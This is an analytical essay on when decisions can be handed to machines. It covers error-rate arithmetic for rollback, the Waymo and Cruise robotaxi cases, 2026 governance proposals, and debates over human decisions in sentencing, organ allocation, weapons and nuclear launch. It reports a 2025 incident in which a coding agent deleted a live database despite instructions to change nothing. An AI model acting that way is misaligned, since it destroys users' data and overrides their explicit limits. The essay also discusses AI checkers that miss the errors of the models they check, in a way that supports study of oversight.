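People can also stay involved without reviewing every case. Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for information when they encounter something unusual, and the company says this has helped it expand safely. The arrangement is efficient because agents handle only the few situations in which a car contacts them, but it depends on the car detecting when it needs help.

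### Catching a failure before it spreads

Test results can mislead, so an organisation has to allow for the chance that a machine will do badly in use. Suppose humans err in 2% of cases and a machine erred in 1.5% of cases in tests. There is a 10% chance that something about the real setting will defeat the machine, in which case it will err in 10% of cases. Its expected error rate is:

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.35%

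That is worse than 2%, so the organisation should keep the humans, even though the machine will probably be better.

Now suppose that if the failure occurs, the organisation notices it after a tenth of the cases and humans take over the rest. The average error rate in that event is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. The expected error rate becomes:

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 2.8% = 1.63%

The organisation should now automate. The machine and the chance of failure are the same as before, so the decision changes only because the organisation can roll back. With these numbers, automation is better as long as the organisation notices the failure before the machine has handled 56% of the cases.

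By the same arithmetic, the machine's error rate in tests would have to be below about 1.1% without rollback, which is 44% lower than the human rate. With rollback after a tenth of the cases, it would only have to be below about 1.9%, or 4% lower than the human rate. Demanding a machine that is far better than a human makes sense where a failure could continue unnoticed, but a long wait for one does more harm than it prevents if somebody would catch the failure early.

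Reviewing every case is a poor substitute for rollback here. The reviewers described above would reduce the failed machine's error rate from 10% to 6.9% but slightly raise the working machine's. The overall expected error rate would be about 2.4%.

Noticing the failure can take little work. If staff checked 100 random cases and stopped the machine when they found five or more errors, they would stop the failed version 98% of the time and the good version about 2% of the time. But they must be able to recognise an error when they see it. A wrong tax calculation is visible at once, but a cancer in a patient whom the machine sent home may take years to appear, and by then the machine may have handled nearly all the cases.

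Someone must also be ready to take the work back. If the humans were out of practice and now erred in 4% of cases, the expected error rate would be 1.81%, so automation would still be worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if they erred in more than about 6%. If the organisation had dismissed them, it could not roll back. Cities with driverless taxis still have plenty of human drivers, but they might not after decades of automation.

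Rollback prevents further errors but doesn't correct those the machine has already made. In a programme of 100,000 cases, the failed machine would decide 10,000 before anyone stopped it and get 1,000 wrong, compared with 200 for humans. The organisation could correct the 800 extra errors if they involved small payments, but not if they caused fatal crashes. The machine would still be better on average, but a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept a 10% chance of such an outcome, or insist that the first stage be much smaller than 10,000 cases.

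A fleet of cars running the same program can also fail all at once. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it, and that a power cut affecting traffic lights could confuse hundreds of cars at the same time.

### Cruise's withdrawal

Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco was Cruise, owned by General Motors. In August 2023 a state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. As Koopman records, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet.

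On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

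This rollback worked in the sense that the regulator could withdraw permission and people in San Francisco still had other ways to travel. But halving the fleet in August had not dealt with the fault that appeared in October, because nobody knew about it. Cruise estimated that, without the software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare will usually stay hidden until it hurts someone, however carefully a company watches its averages. Every car had the fault from the start, so "after a tenth of the cases" would have meant little. The only protections against such faults are better testing of what a car does after a crash and keeping the fleet small while the company has little experience.

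The department said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A rollback can't begin until the information that triggers it arrives, and here Cruise, which had the most to lose from a suspension, controlled that information.

### Someone to answer

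The Cruise case also bears on whether anyone is responsible for a machine's mistakes. The law can decide in advance who pays for them. This addresses much of the worry that when a learned system behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, blaming them would be unfair and nobody else could be blamed. A taxi company can be liable for its cars' crashes whether or not any engineer was careless, and an insurer can make sure that the victim receives the money.

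Assigning liability for a crash does not settle who decides that the cars are ready. Koopman (2023) calls this the main ethical issue in driverless vehicles and argues that decisions to deploy lack independent technical oversight. Waymo approves each software version against its own acceptance criteria, as part of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use). The later crash figures suggest that Waymo has judged well, but they do not show that another company would. An outside body with access to the same evidence would be in a better position to refuse deployment.

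Koopman also objects to how companies use blame. If another driver runs a red light and hits a driverless car, the other driver is at fault, but a careful human in the car's place might have seen the danger and stopped. A regulator learns more by asking whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash, and answering that requires the car's recordings.

How people can contest a decision depends on the harm it causes. Someone hit by a taxi cannot appeal against the collision, so they need the recordings, compensation and a regulator able to order a change. Someone refused a benefit needs a person with the power to reverse the decision before the rent is due. Michigan's fraud system failed to provide this even to people who could easily have proved their innocence.

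### Conditions proposed in 2026

Two proposals from 2026 try to turn premises like these into rules. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI systems that build, defend and attack software, Ghanem (2026) judges each action by five properties: how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for a competent person to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Ghanem puts the ability to undo a mistake first because it "converts an error into a cost".

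Those properties limit how much autonomy a system may have. It may act entirely alone only when a mistake would do little harm, the action can be reversed quickly and automatically, an independent check exists, and attackers have little opportunity. If a decision must be made too quickly for competent review, the system may act within limits a person has set in advance, provided its action can be reversed or independently checked. A person can still halt the system, and audits a sample of its decisions afterwards. If a mistake would be serious or permanent and there is time for review, a person must approve each action.

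Ghanem also treats a high volume of actions as a reason to give the machine more autonomy. When people must approve more actions than they can properly examine, they may catch more errors by auditing a sample than by nominally approving everything. Ghanem proposes this as a hypothesis to test.

A 2025 incident shows why limits on what a machine can do matter more than instructions. A coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its user had told it to change nothing. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. The developer then separated test data from live data so the agent could no longer reach the live database by mistake.

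A second AI model may not meet the requirement for an independent check, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the first model's errors that the checker misses by the share of errors from other sources that it misses. Suppose the first model errs in 1.5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors that testers plant. If the two models were independent, errors would get past both in 0.15% of cases. If the checker instead misses 40% of the first model's own errors, the ratio is 4 and errors get past both in 0.6% of cases. Ghanem cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, so a more capable checker may not solve the problem.

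The second proposal, *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), comes from a research laboratory at the bank Santander. It sets five gates that a job must pass before it is automated. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It must then score below 0.70, on scales from 0 to 1, for the loss of unwritten expertise, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and damage to trust. A job that fails on expertise or resilience stays with people. The regulatory score includes the cost of restoring human oversight, which most business cases for automation leave out.

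These gates address the weakest point in many rollback plans, which is that nobody will be left to do the work. But the scoring can hide this problem. In one example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for loss of resilience and passes that gate. If automation is acceptable only because it can be rolled back, the lack of a fallback should rule it out, whatever the other scores are. The researchers chose the weights by consensus within their laboratory and applied them to simplified examples, so there is no evidence yet that the gates lead to better decisions.

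Neither proposal fits driverless cars exactly. Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions are often impossible to undo. A crash can't be undone, and a person has no time to approve the braking that might prevent it. If Ghanem's rule did apply, a driverless taxi could operate only within set limits and only if someone independent could check its driving. Waymo's service comes fairly close to that because it operates in defined areas, outsiders can examine its crash reports and regulators can suspend it. Cruise had the same kinds of limits and the same regulators, but the state department said it had not received the full facts.

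## Decisions said to need a human however accurate the machine

A good enough safety record can settle most arguments about a driverless taxi, but many people would still object to a machine that sentenced a prisoner, chose who received a kidney or ordered a killing, even if it made fewer mistakes than any human. If they are right, some decisions should never reach the last stage of a plan, whatever evidence the earlier stages produce.

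### Objections that better performance would answer

One way to sort the objections is to ask which would remain if the machine made no factual mistakes and treated similar people alike. Complaints about bias would mostly disappear. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant parole or a loan, changing only the person's age, race and gender. The model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discriminating, greatly reduced these differences.

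That model is long out of date, and its makers did not endorse using it for such decisions. But the experiment shows that developers can measure and reduce this kind of fault. Someone who objects only to bias should accept a machine once it is less biased than the people it would replace.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that machines would not necessarily improve on badly flawed human deciders, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that a comparison of error rates leaves out. Four arguments have been made about what those considerations are: that a person is owed reasons from someone able to reconsider, that punishing and killing require an agent who can bear responsibility, that some choices have no agreed right answer, and that authority over citizens must come from accountable people.

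### Reasons from someone able to reconsider

When a government refuses someone a benefit or takes away their liberty, it owes them its reasons. Those reasons are of little use unless the person can respond to them and the response might change the decision. A human should therefore decide, because a machine can only apply its rule and cannot reconsider whether the rule makes sense in this case.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts this argument and several related ones. He points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. A program also has reasons behind it, because people chose its goal and its data, though long before the case arose. And a human decision can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger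 who judges them in minutes and may simply dislike them.

The point about missing reasons is the weakest of these, because a government that often fails to explain its decisions may still owe people explanations. The point about humiliation is stronger. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who largely agrees with Huq, notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically. Customers who have used that system are more likely to return to eBay than those who never had a dispute.

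The claim that machines cannot reconsider has also become harder to defend since 2020, because current language models can read an objection and change their answer. An agency would still have to decide when the model may depart from the rule, and a model that accepted any well-written objection would favour people who write well over those with the best case.

Requiring a human signature does not guarantee that a human did the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for a program to draft rulings in disputes over unemployment benefits. The program would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result with its own analysis. A human referee who agreed would sign the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive written reasons under a human name, but five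 minutes is too short to weigh a contested hearing, so the referee might be unable to defend those reasons if the claimant challenged them.

### Appeal to a human instead of a human first decision

A human could hear appeals against the machine's decisions without deciding every case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest an AI's decision, modelled on the procedures that American law requires before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

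Huq discusses a case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who was then refused housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. But Huq warns that some people who appeal will have weak claims and the money or education to argue them well, and that a human reviewer will sometimes believe them.

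Whether appeals reduce errors depends on who appeals. Suppose a machine refuses 2,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly. On appeal, a human reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrongly refused people are likelier to appeal | Everyone is equally likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 190 of 1,900 | 380 of 1,900 |
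| Wrong refusals corrected | 48 | 16 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 19 | 38 |
| Errors left among the 2,000 | 71 | 122 |

With these numbers, appeals reduce the total only if wrongly refused people are more than about 2.4 times as likely to appeal as correctly refused people. An agency can raise that ratio by telling people exactly which fact led to the refusal, because those with a false entry in their file will recognise it. The total counts every error equally, but if refusing an eligible family does five times as much harm as paying an ineligible one, appeals are worthwhile even in the right-hand column.

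Huq would rather correct the program for everyone than correct cases one at a time, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. But appeals in individual cases can show that the program needs correcting, and so help to improve it if the agency acts on them. The Australian agency that ran Robodebt did not act on them.

Some European lawyers have reached a similar view of the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that this right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. The paper's proposed replacement would involve people before, after and above the automated decision as well as within it. However, legislators need not wait for philosophers to agree on a foundation for such a right. Shany (2023) finds that those who created new human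 rights have justified them by broad political support and an analysis of the problem, as well as by moral claims.

### Sentencing

A criminal sentence expresses blame as well as imposing hardship. Blaming someone is a moral act, and whoever does it should be able to answer for it. A machine cannot feel the weight of a wrongful sentence or suffer any consequence for it. On this argument, a human must pass sentence even if a machine would choose the same number of years.

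Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue from equality that people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged, as jurors are, so that each can think they might have been the defendant. They say that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, which courts with AI judges might achieve in another way. Role-reversibility is also rather theoretical, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to be charged with the crimes of poverty that fill many courtrooms.

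Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), argues that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so no defendant has a right to it. That is correct about rights but leaves open whether a legal system needs somebody with the power to be merciful. A pardon board could exercise that power after a machine had set the sentence, so the need for mercy does not by itself require a human to set the sentence.

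Huq also considers whether machines use the wrong kind of evidence to assign blame. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. I believe it is blue now because of that statistic, while my friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen were green, her belief would change and mine would not. Now suppose nine-tenths of the people in a crowd broke windows. A court that convicted everyone present on that basis would punish people who had broken nothing, and would give people in the next crowd no reason to hold back. This is a good argument against convicting people on statistics, but it applies equally to a human judge who relies on them. A machine could also examine video of the individual instead.

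The record of human sentencing counts against these arguments. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple scoring system, advisory instead of binding. Huq cites research finding that differences between judges then grew sharply, roughly doubling in some courts, so that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq acknowledges that whether a disparity is unjust depends on the purpose of punishment, but no theory of punishment justifies basing a sentence on which judge happens to be available.

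Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a middle position in 2016, ruling that a judge may consider a risk score but may not make it the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges who defer to the score could easily satisfy this rule on paper. Human judges are inconsistent, so a better division of work would use the machine to help with consistency. It could show a judge how far a proposed sentence differs from those in similar cases, and the judge could then change the sentence or explain the difference in open court. The judge would still decide what the offender deserves and answer for that decision.

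### Who gets the kidney

Accuracy can justify using a machine only where there is a right answer for it to match. If two patients need the same kidney, and one is younger while the other has children to support, informed people disagree about who should have it, so no test can show that the machine chooses correctly.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on choices of this kind. In one experiment, each model was given the same 14 pairs of imaginary patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models generally agreed with most people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but often disagreed about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer dependants.

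Each model's answers also varied much less than answers varied from person to person. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from the models in that comparison. When the researchers offered a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, the models rarely used it. Further training on a few human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, though still not in quite the way people do.

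These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison is weaker evidence against them than it seems because it sets many different people against one model asked repeatedly. A single person with firm views would also give the same answer every time. The difference between many people and one model still matters, because one model could choose for a whole country. Suppose 1,000 pairs of patients are equally deserving except that one patient in each pair has children. Flipping a coin for each pair would give parents about 500 of the kidneys, while using a model with even a slight, consistent preference for patients without children would give parents none.

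This does not mean a doctor should choose each time, because doctors have no agreed answer either, and patients' chances would depend on which doctor they had. American transplant policy avoids this problem by having a computer rank the patients for each donated kidney by published rules, based on factors such as waiting time and how well the organ matches. A patient's doctors can decline the offer. The computer strongly influences the order, but people debated the rules in public and can change them. A language model that weighed the same facts by a method nobody had approved would lack that justification, even if its choices were similar.

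Most participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) recommended that a human make the final decision, although many recognised the flaws in human moral judgement and hoped AI could reduce them. Huq, a critic of the right to a human decision, agrees that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future. This is a large concession, since many legal disputes have such a component.

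### Lethal force

The responsibility argument is most serious when the decision is to kill. On this view, killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for choosing the target. An autonomous weapon cannot be held responsible, and the commander who launched it may not have been able to foresee whom it would attack. If it kills the wrong person, there may be nobody the victim's family or a court can properly blame.

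One reply is that a commander can answer for the decision to send the weapon, as with a long-range missile. This works if the commander has confined it to a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets, such as incoming missiles or tanks in open country. It works badly for a weapon that searches a city for people who look like fighters. The other reply is that insisting on soldiers could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in 3% of strikes and a machine did so in 1%, anyone who holds the responsibility argument regardless of accuracy would have to accept 20 more wrongful attacks in every 1,000 strikes.

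Keeping a person involved may also reduce how often force is used. Huq observes that full automation would make each drone strike cheaper, and that there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if this restrained killing without seriously harming a war effort. By that reasoning, the slowness of human review is an advantage in war, though it is a drawback in a hospital.

Some killings may be wrong no matter who or what makes the decision. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the law treated the people aboard as objects. Human officials would have made that decision, so putting a person in charge does not meet every objection based on dignity.

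The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might meet the requirement by judging when and where to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use, though there are exceptions, including some defensive systems. The department can revise the directive.

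In 2026 the department and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits on Claude's use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

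The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

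Neither ruling settles whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Anthropic's public objection to autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough, which better performance could resolve. It objects to domestic surveillance on the ground that it violates fundamental rights, however accurate the system is. The department can argue that elected leaders, not a private supplier, should set the limits on military force. That is a fair point about authority, but it makes the department's own rules the main safeguard, and "any lawful use" excludes only what the law already prohibits.

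### Nuclear launch

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without the support of the United States or Russia.

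Nobody could show that a machine for warning of nuclear attack was accurate enough, so the question of what to do with a perfectly accurate one hardly arises. Suppose the true chance of an attack on any given day is one in 10 million, and a warning system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in a million. About ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was no higher than one day in a million would require running the system for three million days, or about 8,200 years, without a false alarm. Simulations could supply more cases, but only of situations that somebody had thought of.

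A human can use knowledge that the warning system lacks. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported that a handful of American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. One case does not show that officers are reliable, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. But a mistaken launch would be irreversible and might kill millions, while a pause to check usually does little harm.

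The main argument for automatic retaliation is that it would deter an enemy who hoped to kill a country's leaders first. A country can address most of that concern by protecting its leaders' communications and giving surviving officers authority to act. These measures still leave the decision to a person, who can recognise a false alarm.

### Advice on whether to go to war

A human kept in charge of the launch can still be given bad advice. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines AI systems that would do the work of senior analysts, such as setting out what an enemy is likely to do and recommending a response. The system's nominal influence would be low because leaders would formally decide everything, but its actual influence could be great, especially if it had processed thousands of intelligence reports that no leader had time to read.

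The usual ways of gathering evidence fail here. Müller and colleagues contrast such a system with a secret code, whose failure can come to light when the enemy acts on a message it has read. But if a government attacks first because a system interpreted troop movements as preparation for war, nobody can find out whether the enemy would have attacked. Such decisions are also rare, and each typically involves a new enemy, so there is no long run of similar cases in which to count errors.

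Governments could still measure the machine's influence in exercises. Suppose 40 teams of officials receive the same intelligence, and the organisers randomly give half of them a machine assessment that an attack is imminent and the other half an assessment that it is not. If 12 of the 20 teams told that an attack is imminent choose to strike, and 4 of the other 20 do, the system's influence is 0.4, although every team was free to ignore it. Officials in an exercise know nobody will die, so the figure for a real crisis might be higher or lower. But a figure like 0.4 would be a strong reason to change how the system presents its conclusions.

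Müller and colleagues stress the role of integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation and explain its users and developers to each other. Integrators could require leaders to record their own view before they see the machine's, and could keep a separate team of analysts who never see it. Such measures would slow a decision, which is a serious drawback if an attack is coming. Still, relaxing safeguards because a system is "only advisory" makes least sense for a decision to start a war, since even a small influence on it could lead to many thousands of deaths.

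### Governing society and completing a task

Power over citizens is legitimate only if they can hold whoever exercises it accountable. Voters can remove a government, and a minister can dismiss an official, but nobody can hold a machine accountable for its decisions. So machines should not exercise that power, however well they would use it.

A legislature can reply that it already governs through rules and remains accountable for a program it has adopted and can withdraw. Refusing a good program can also leave people worse off. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 and went back to relying on people's choices, which turned up far fewer. Residents were entitled to make that decision through their city government, even though it was probably a bad one. The accountability argument supports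 their right to decide how the city selects pipes, but it does not show that a person has to select each one.

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether people should ever hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters of that view cite driverless cars, arguing that once a machine is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future.

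Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and argued separately that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

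Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. He said Axios's report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

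The argument from driverless cars supports handing over well-defined tasks, but not the power to govern. A car's safety record can show that it drives well, but not that its maker or its software is entitled to set the speed limit. Many decisions involve both. A program that grants bail completes a well-defined task and also exercises the state's power to imprison. The same is true of one that decides who has committed benefit fraud. A 2024 essay by Amodei describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Those systems would be governing when they chose what to reward, even though making each payment would be a task.

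A society could also hand government over to machines one task at a time. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will no longer understand the financial and political systems that control their lives. Voters might then keep the formal power to change a policy but depend on the same machines for information about what it does and what would happen if they changed it. An election is a form of rollback, and any rollback requires people who can tell that something has gone wrong and can still do the work themselves.
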